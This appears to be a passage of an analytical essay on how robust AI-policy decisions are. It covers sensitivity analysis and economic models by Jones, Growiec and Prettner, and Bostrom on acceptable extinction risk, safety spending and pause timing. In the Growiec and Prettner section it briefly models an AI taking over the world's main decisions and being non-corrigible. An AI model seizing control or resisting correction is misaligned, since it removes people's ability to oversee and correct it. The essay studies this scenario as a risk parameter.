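Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, df is the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations), and q is the fraction of the estimate that the confounder has to remove. For an estimate with t = 4 and df = 400, a confounder would have to explain 18% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to reduce the estimate to zero (q = 1). It would have to explain only about 7% to reduce the estimate by 35% (q = 0.35), which is enough to reverse the certification decision.

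Looking only for the point where an effect reaches zero can miss a reversal. In *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, Masten and Poirier (2022) examined a popular measure called Oster's delta, which compares the influence of unmeasured factors with that of measured ones. Economists usually treat a result as robust if delta has to exceed 1 to explain it away. In data on social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, delta had to reach −32 before the effect could be exactly zero, but only 0.586 before it could be negative, because the estimate can jump across zero without equaling it. Masten and Poirier prove that with this measure a change of sign never needs a delta above 1, unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be. An analyst who searches only for N = 0 could miss a reversal in the same way in a policy model that contains jumps.

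Measured factors may also be correlated with missing ones. For example, a study of certification might control for company size but not caution, and large companies may be more cautious. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness in such cases.

When two assumptions are in doubt, the limit becomes a curve. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) studied the effect of child soldiering on wages, using survey data from northern Uganda. The first assumption was that, among people with similar measured characteristics, it was effectively random who became a child soldier. The second was that each person would have had the same rank in the wage distribution whether or not they had been a child soldier. Masten and Poirier varied how far each assumption failed and mapped the combinations under which the data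 still supported a given conclusion. Sufficiently weak conclusions were robust to failures of both assumptions. Some stronger ones were robust to failures of the second but not necessarily of the first.

Their breakdown frontier resembles the breaking frontier of a policy model, but crossing it only makes the evidence inconclusive, whereas crossing the breaking frontier means the other option is better.

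In a model of AI policy, these methods suit inputs estimated from observational data, which might include the effectiveness of certificates or the share of developers who moved after an earlier regulation, but not probabilities that experts supply. Carlsmith's 0.40 for alignment difficulty is a judgment rather than an association between two measured quantities, so there are no treated and untreated groups to compare and no residual variation to explain. The closest equivalent for such probabilities is to ask how strongly the premises would have to depend on each other to reverse the decision.

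These tools also cover only missing common causes. A perfect randomised trial of certificates would have no confounding, but it would still miss displacement if it counted incidents only among the developers who stayed.

### Testing a policy under rival diagrams

If nobody can say which diagram is right, the analyst can draw several and test the policy under each. The analyst can take some of them from existing disagreements about AI risk. For example, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for restructuring Carlsmith's diagram so that catastrophe is the default and several things have to go right to prevent it.

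Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also start from catastrophe, but in their model any one of four developments is enough to save humanity: AI progress stalls, people ban the dangerous research, the systems have harmless goals, or people can reliably control them. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that this model fits only a sudden catastrophe. If AI gradually weakens many connected institutions, a stall in progress would not remove the danger from systems already in use. If each of the four developments has an independent 50% chance of happening, the risk is about 6% when one is enough, but 31% when humanity needs at least two.

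Vredenburgh's objection also affects the choice of policy. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection is. She replies that a system slowly losing its resilience may give no such warning. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks that run short of cash can borrow from each other, so their troubles don't lead to stricter rules until it is too late. She argues that it is important with this kind of risk to monitor the whole system and test how it handles shocks, as central banks now do.

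Software can search some of the alternatives. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) treats changes to a network's probability tables and changes to its arrows as interventions, and calculates guaranteed limits on how badly a decision rule could perform under either. In one example, an insurer gives a discount to drivers who have taken a driving class. Reckless drivers then take the class to get the discount, and the class no longer identifies careful drivers. A compulsory safety certificate could become uninformative in the same way. The method was designed for classifiers, and the arrows it adds can only join variables already in the network, so it could not discover displacement in a model with no variable for where development happens.

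The table shows the certification rule under five diagrams, with the averages of all the inputs at their base values.

| Diagram | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| No displacement | 0.016 |
| Original certification example | 0.008 |
| Pace of progress affects premises 4 and 5 | 0.011 |
| Pace of progress also affects the certificates | −0.001 |
| The most dangerous project sets the risk | −0.061 |

In the last diagram, one reckless project is enough to cause the catastrophe, so the size of the displaced share doesn't matter. As soon as any developer leaves, the risk doubles from 5.1% to 10.3%.

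The rule is worthwhile in three diagrams out of five, but its average net benefit across all five is −0.005. Both results depend on which diagrams the analyst happened to draw, so neither is decisive. The three favourable diagrams closely resemble one another, and she could easily add more favourable or unfavourable ones. If a policy had to succeed under every diagram to count as robust, almost every policy would fail, while a majority vote could approve a policy that is disastrous under a minority of diagrams. Plümper and Traunmüller (2020) found a similar problem in *The Sensitivity of Sensitivity Analysis*, where they tested regression results on simulated data. Which results counted as robust depended heavily on the definition of robustness, and no definition reliably avoided both false alarms and missed errors.

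An analyst could weight each causal diagram by its probability of being right. In other fields, the weights might come from how well each model has predicted past events. There is no record of AI catastrophes to test these diagrams against, so the weights would have to come from expert judgement, and a diagram that nobody has thought of would get no weight.

The weight given to a diagram can also have a breaking point. If the only two possibilities are the diagram in the original example and the one in which a single reckless project is enough, the government should reject the rule once it gives the second diagram a probability above about 12%. That is a demanding standard for a question on which experts have so little evidence. But the government may be able to change the policy so that its value depends less on which diagram is right. Suppose it could get neighbouring countries to adopt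 basic safety standards, so that displaced development was no more dangerous than before (m = 1). If this cost nothing extra, the rule would be worthwhile until the probability of the second diagram passed about 57%.

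## How much extinction risk would justify stopping AI development?

The certification rule assumes that somebody will build powerful AI, and tries to make the process safer. A more drastic policy is to stop AI development. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024) calculated the highest chance of human extinction at which a society should still go ahead. This cutoff is a breaking point for the probability of extinction. It ranges from about 2% to more than 90%, depending on how much people value getting richer and what else AI would do for them.

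### The planner's choice

In the main version of the model, a planner decides once for everybody. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a probability δ that everyone dies as soon as the technology arrives. Total welfare is the utility of everyone alive in each future year, with less weight on later years, and extinction has a utility of zero. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with AI when nothing goes wrong, the planner should develop AI as long as

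(1 − δ)U₁ > U₀

The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

The utility function turns a year's consumption, C, into welfare:

u(C) = ū + C^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log C if γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) is the function's curvature, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. To choose ū, Jones starts from the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of someone with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. If today's average consumption is one unit, a year of life today has a utility of 6 whatever the curvature.

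| Curvature γ | Utility at today's consumption | At ten times as much | At unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 8.3 | no limit |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, which can therefore grow without limit. When γ = 2, utility has an upper limit, and an average American has already reached six-sevenths of it.

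With γ = 2, utility after t years of growth at rate g is 7 − exp(−gt). The weight on each future year falls by 2% a year, half from discounting (net of births) and half from deaths. The weighted average utility over the whole future is therefore 7 − 0.02/(0.02 + g), or 6.5 with ordinary growth and 6.83 with AI, so the cutoff is 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9%. With log utility, the average is 6 + g/0.02, which is 7 without AI and 11 with it, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 36%.

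The table gives Jones's cutoffs. He uses γ = 1.01 to stand for log utility, and the last two columns are for a scenario in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

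In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones summarises the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but in the 2023 table that is true only for γ = 3.

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because utility has a ceiling. For γ = 2, it raises average utility from 6.83 to 7 and raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

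### A risk that returns every year

Jones also has a simpler model in which the danger depends on how long people use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and the planner chooses when to stop. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% risk of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. This loss is smaller than the 10% gain, so the planner should start using AI.

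As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption. The planner stops when

u(C)/(u′(C) × C) = g/δ

Here δ is the annual risk, u′(C) is the utility of a little extra consumption, and the left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With these numbers, the planner stops when that value reaches 10. Under log utility, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk is 33%. With γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years, by which time consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years, and the total risk is 2%.

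If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%, so the planner should never start. The breaking point is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, for every γ, so in this version curvature affects how long to use AI but not whether to start. The drop from 40 years to none is also less abrupt than it looks, since a planner with log utility would stop after about seven years at an annual risk of 1.5%. Jones says that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody has measured the annual risk well enough to know whether it is above or below 1.7%.

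### Longer lives

Medicine changes the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 the most. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 to 200 years. The weight on future years then falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, so the total weight on the future rises from 50 years to about 67. For γ = 2, total welfare is 6.5 × 50, or 325, without AI and about 458 with it, which gives a cutoff of 29%. Almost all of this comes from the longer lives, since the cutoff would still be 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

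Curvature matters much less here because the ceiling limits the utility of a single year, not the number of years. As Jones puts it, deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units". Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI in return for a cure.

But the 29% cutoff depends on how much medicine would improve if AI development stopped. The model keeps the death rate at 1% forever in the world without AI. If ordinary research would halve that rate in 50 years, the cutoff falls to about 20%.

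### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, reach a much stricter conclusion. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. It arrives with probability p₁ and then takes over the world's main decisions with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

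p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, this is 19%. The good outcome, which they call cornucopia, requires a takeover by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible. A takeover is necessary because they assume human decision-makers would otherwise hold growth back.

Their baseline has a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75% without one. They report the most that a planner should accept under four kinds of risk:

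| Kind of risk | When the planner should develop AI |
|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | Probability below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | At least 196 years after the takeover |
| Extinction after 50 years because the AI is not corrigible, plus a 0.003% immediate risk | Probability of non-corrigibility below 1.2% |
| An annual risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

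The first three results are almost the same result. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 has 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Everything after year 50 has 22% of the weight, so the planner can accept a higher probability of extinction at that date.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. Even the 0.38% chance of doom they list for superforecasters would be too high. But with log utility, the highest immediate risk the planner would accept rises from 0.28% to 45%.

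Most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of 0.28% and Jones's comes from the value of life. Curvature can't explain it, because Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% with the same curvature of 1.5 and growth of 10%. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, then start the economy at today's level. Their published results match a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like annual consumption in dollars. At that level, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million. Replacing the 430 with Jones's figure of 6, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit on immediate risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

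Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. In their tables they vary growth, curvature and the discount rate, but not the starting level of consumption, which in this case matters more than any plausible change in the discount rate. They could defend a very high value of life by arguing that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. But that is a moral claim, and a planner who accepts it should state it openly instead of letting it follow from a choice of units.

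### Is curvature a fact or a value?

The last four of Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 10%, his original estimate of the chance of catastrophe if powerful planning systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. At that risk, with AI growth of 10% and no change in the death rate, the breaking point for γ, the curvature of utility, is about 1.5 in Jones's model. A planner with a lower γ should develop AI, and one with a higher γ should stop. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say comfortably covers the reasonable empirical estimates. Curvature therefore has high decision sensitivity, and their preferred value of 1.5 is almost exactly at the breaking point.

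Better estimates of γ might not settle the question. Economists estimate γ from individuals' choices involving fairly modest changes in income, but these models use it to determine whether everyone should risk death to become fifty times richer. Growiec and Prettner concede that a person's wish to keep consumption steady over time may not be a good guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept. They suggest that later work use a more general utility function that separates the two.

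Moral views also affect the choice of γ. With log utility, infinite wealth would justify a 99% risk of extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing", and says that his reaction is consistent with a large economics literature that focuses on a γ above 1. Judging a parameter by its implications is reasonable, but it means that his view of which gambles are acceptable has helped to determine the model's results. Data can show how individuals value extra income, but whether a planner should apply the same curve to the survival of the species is an ethical question.

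In Jones's model, the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lead to lower cutoffs.

### Who is the planner, and who counts?

The planner in these models decides for an average person, but real people differ in what they stand to gain. With γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 4.9% for someone with average American consumption, 10% for someone with half as much, and 2.4% for someone with twice as much. Extra income is worth more to poor people, so they have more reason to accept the risk, provided their incomes would grow as fast as everyone else's.

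The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to take risks. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may not share the average person's risk tolerance. Growiec and Prettner think political leaders and the heads of AI companies may have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk, and may also feel that competition forces them to gamble. If such people have roughly log utility, they could accept a 30% risk of extinction while the average person would refuse a 5% risk.

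Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, which puts much more weight on later generations, the cutoff for γ = 2 with infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. This calculation holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and the planner counts the extra people as a benefit. The cutoff can also be high without faster population growth. In a variant with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

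A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that the model leaves out digital minds and the enormous future that humanity might have in space, and so greatly overvalues options that risk extinction. Adding that future to the model does not always lower the cutoff. Suppose that it is worth a very large amount, F. If people could reach it without AI, F belongs on both sides of the comparison:

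δ* = 1 − (U₀ + F)/(U₁ + F)

As F grows, the cutoff falls towards zero, and almost no risk is acceptable. But if only AI could make such a future possible, F is added to U₁ alone, and the cutoff rises towards 100%. So the objection is right if humanity could develop AI later or do without it, and wrong if stopping now means giving up that future for good.

### Options other than developing or stopping

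A planner can stop AI development only if everyone complies. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* keeps the assumption that society can decide collectively but calls it "a big if!" If one country stops and others continue, its people still face much of the risk, so the cutoffs in the table don't apply to that country's decision.

Even a planner with full control has more than two options. In his slides, Jones mentions focusing on narrow AI, for example in medical research. Suppose narrow AI could halve the death rate with no extinction risk, while consumption kept growing at 2%. For γ = 2, the cutoff for general AI would then fall from 29% to about 4%, because the planner would no longer need general AI to get the longer lives. So the strongest argument for accepting a high risk depends on medical progress being impossible without the most dangerous systems.

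She could also develop AI and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes development as given and asks how much of GDP people should spend on this. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = δ₀[1 − φ + φ × exp(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. To make α easier to interpret, he asks what part of the removable risk would disappear if people spent a year's GDP on safety. In his baseline, that would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

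Even with this pessimistic view of safety work, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the best annual spending when one parameter changes and the others stay at their base values.

| Parameter | Base value | At a lower value | At a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
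| Share that spending could remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

Spending on safety work falls when the work is weak, because less of it is worth buying, and also when it is very effective, because people need less of it.

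These amounts are large because American agencies already put a high value on life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The baseline counts only people alive today. If the planner also counts one future generation of the same size, spending rises to 29.5%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

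The best amount to spend is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove the removable risk, in years of GDP. The base values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. This is an approximation, and the exact calculation gives about 4. The risk, the removable share or the effectiveness would therefore have to fall to between a quarter and a third of its base value before spending nothing was best. Halving both the risk and the removable share would come very close to that point.

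Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. In 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending would have been ineffective. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, particularly for effectiveness, which nobody has measured. In his slides, he claims more modestly that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify.

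Growiec and Prettner arrive at a much larger number. With log utility, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is the most the planner would give up for complete safety, whereas Jones calculates the best amount to spend on an imperfect remedy. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because consumption in their scenario grows by 30% a year and would make up the loss in about seven years. The 87.5% figure is less sensitive to the value of life than their limit on acceptable risk is. With Jones's value, the planner would still give up about 80%.

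Spending on safety can also reverse the decision to stop. With γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, a planner facing a 6% risk should stop, because the cutoff is 4.9%. If safety work could lower the risk to 4% at a small enough cost, she should do that work first and then develop AI. Jones suggests that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* gives the planner the option to pause.

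## When does pausing AI development stop being worth its cost?

A planner can also delay AI instead of developing it now or giving it up for good. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but meanwhile people go on dying of diseases that a successful AI might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay should last when these are its main benefit and main harm. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

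### Launching now or never

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If people have L₀ years left on average without it and L₁ years with it, and there is a probability p that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p)L₁ is greater than L₀. The breaking point is therefore

p = 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. For L₁, he supposes that AI-led medicine gives everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, which puts the breaking point at about 97%. The breaking point would be 50% if AI only doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, and 33% if it added 20 years.

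This is why Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. But his formula uses average life expectancy, which doesn't show how the extra years are distributed. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only 1% of people got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to about 54 years, and the breaking point would fall to 25%.

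### The best delay

In the next model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and the decision-maker picks the launch date. Write h₀ for the annual death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), h₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ for today's risk and r for the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. Life expectancy is highest with a delay of

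t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(h₀ + r)/(h₀ − h₁)]

When this is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. That happens whenever today's risk is at or below

p* = (h₀ − h₁)/(h₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year. A fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of people miss a launch they would have survived. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

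The table combines some of Bostrom's delays with the value of p* for each rate of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once if risk is below | Delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
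| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The rate of safety progress also has a breaking point, below which waiting isn't worthwhile. If the starting risk is 20%, the risk must fall by more than about 9% a year, but if the starting risk is 50%, a fall of 2.3% a year is enough. As progress gets faster beyond this point, the best delay first gets longer and then gets shorter, because the safety work is finished sooner. The best delay is therefore longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

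The formula for p* doesn't contain the starting risk. Someone who starts at 80% waits much longer than someone who starts at 20%, but if the risk falls by 10% a year, both should launch when it reaches about 19%. This is a very high chance of extinction to accept, and it is so high because a person who expects to gain more than a thousand years of life from the launch has a strong reason not to die before it happens.

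Near these breaking points, the choice between launching and waiting may make very little difference. In the case with the eight-month delay, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the full eight months adds less than one year. Reporting only that the best choice had changed from "launch" to "wait" would exaggerate the difference.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

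Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. He discounts future years by 3% a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life today, and gives extra years less value when people already have many. These are the best delays when the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Model | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
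| With discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the 1,400 years are far away and count for little. It has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. With no safety progress, a 3% discount rate lowers the breaking point from 97% to 44%. Making life after the launch twice as good then raises it to 72%.

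If life after the launch is better, a higher discount rate can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Bostrom attributes this reversal to the size of the improvement, but it also depends on the rate of safety progress. If life becomes twice as good, his formula implies that a higher discount rate shortens the delay when the risk falls by more than about 2.4% a year and lengthens it when the risk falls more slowly. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7 years.

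For the last row, Bostrom uses the same kind of utility function as Jones but applies it to years of life instead of consumption, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. Someone with this curvature is only mildly cautious and, without discounting, would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the time they have left, compared with 50% for someone with no aversion to risk. Bostrom says that few people would take such a bet on a coin flip, but many might also refuse it at a 30% chance of death.

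### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow down later, when they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. Researchers then reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 10% for another five years and 2% after that. The best pause between developing AGI and deploying it is 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%. If today's risk is 1%, no pause is worthwhile.

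If the decision-maker can also make AGI arrive sooner, Bostrom often recommends doing so. In the same scenario with a risk of 20%, the best launch date moves from 5.3 years away to 1.3. The risk at launch rises from about 8% to about 10%, but people get the benefits four years earlier. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and be ready to slow down just before full deployment.

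The exact lengths of these pauses come mostly from his assumptions. The 3.6-month pause lasts as long as the 0.3 years of very rapid progress he assumes, and the 1.3-year pause also includes the year after that. He recommends a pause in 44 of the 56 combinations of eight scenarios and seven risk levels, and 32 of those pauses end when one of his phases does. If the period of rapid progress lasted three years, many of the recommended pauses would probably last about three years too. The model supports waiting while safety work is going unusually well, but it can't predict how long that will be.

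He also lets the decision-maker respond to safety tests. A dangerous system is more likely to fail them, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario above, with today's risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk at launch. People are better off in both cases because, unlike a fixed delay, testing lets the decision-maker launch safer systems sooner and more dangerous ones later.

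Bostrom does not claim that his results justify any particular policy. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, and a ban could send it to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

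He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months. That might be enough for a 3.6-month pause, but a 1.3-year pause would probably require rivals or governments to cooperate.

### How many people die during a delay?

The model uses a constant death rate before the launch, which has to be 2.5% a year to give an average of 40 more years of life. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The constant rate overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three, because most people alive today will die decades from now.

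For a decision about whether to wait a little longer, h₀ should be the current death rate, 0.75%, instead of 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this change lowers the breaking point for launching at once from 19% to 6%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay becomes about 11 years instead of eight months. The true delay would be a little shorter, because people who are alive now will die at a higher rate as they age.

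The correction matters less if people also discount the future and expect life after the launch to be twice as good. It then lowers the breaking point from 25% to about 15%, and the best delay when the risk starts at 20% rises from zero to 2.4 years.

Different death rates also explain why people who agree about the risk might disagree about a pause. With a constant death rate that leaves ten years to live, the breaking point in the basic model is 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that AI is supposed to provide, so she gains nothing from a launch before she starts to age. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

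A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify a longer pause. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now. One commenter criticised him for not estimating how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but noted that technical progress has been slow so far.

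### Whose lives count?

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to a footnote that lets p stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the simple model. Most people would find that horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

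Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that taking a 97% risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that such a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The commenter accepted the first point but said the same problem affects the later models, in which launching at a high risk is often optimal. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk reaches 32%.

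Another objection is that existing people care about more than their own lifespans, including their children having good lives and humanity continuing. One critic argued that earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he had analysed the person-affecting view as one element of a more plausible view and doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. He added that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one.

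The commenter who objected to the footnote also calculated how much some concern for the future would lengthen the best delay. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would still be 1,008 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in the basic model would lengthen by at least four years. The best delay is so sensitive to this concern because life expectancy changes very slowly around its peak, so people can greatly reduce the risk by giving up a small share of their life expectancy.

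A rule that counts only people alive today might never lead to a launch if safety work keeps falling short of expectations. Say the rule gives a delay of three years, and officials apply it again a year later to the people alive then. In the basic model, if safety work has gone as planned, the risk is lower by then and the new delay is exactly one year shorter. If the expected progress hasn't arrived, the rule might give another three years, and each later calculation could postpone the launch again.

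The paper describes two other ways delay could become endless. People may get frightened each time the date arrives and postpone again. Or those in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, with a new group replacing them before the date arrives. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.

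### Pauses in Jones's model, and a search that stopped too soon

Tom Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to study a similar question about economic growth. He starts from the version of Jones's model in which AI carries a risk of extinction every year that people use it. He then adds 2% growth in the years without AI, so people lose less by giving it up. In one case, this change alone cuts the optimal length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

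He then supposes that AI would bring 30% growth with an annual extinction risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause would lower that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain can reach 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases the pause lowers welfare, because people have to wait for the growth.

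When the planner can choose how long to pause, the best choice is often not to pause at all. Houlden found that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell fairly quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. One optimal pause lasted five years and lowered the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%. Another lasted 13 years and lowered it to 0.27%, after which people could use AI for much longer.

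In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because his code had found local optima, choices that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the new code, some cases he had reported as needing no pause did need one.

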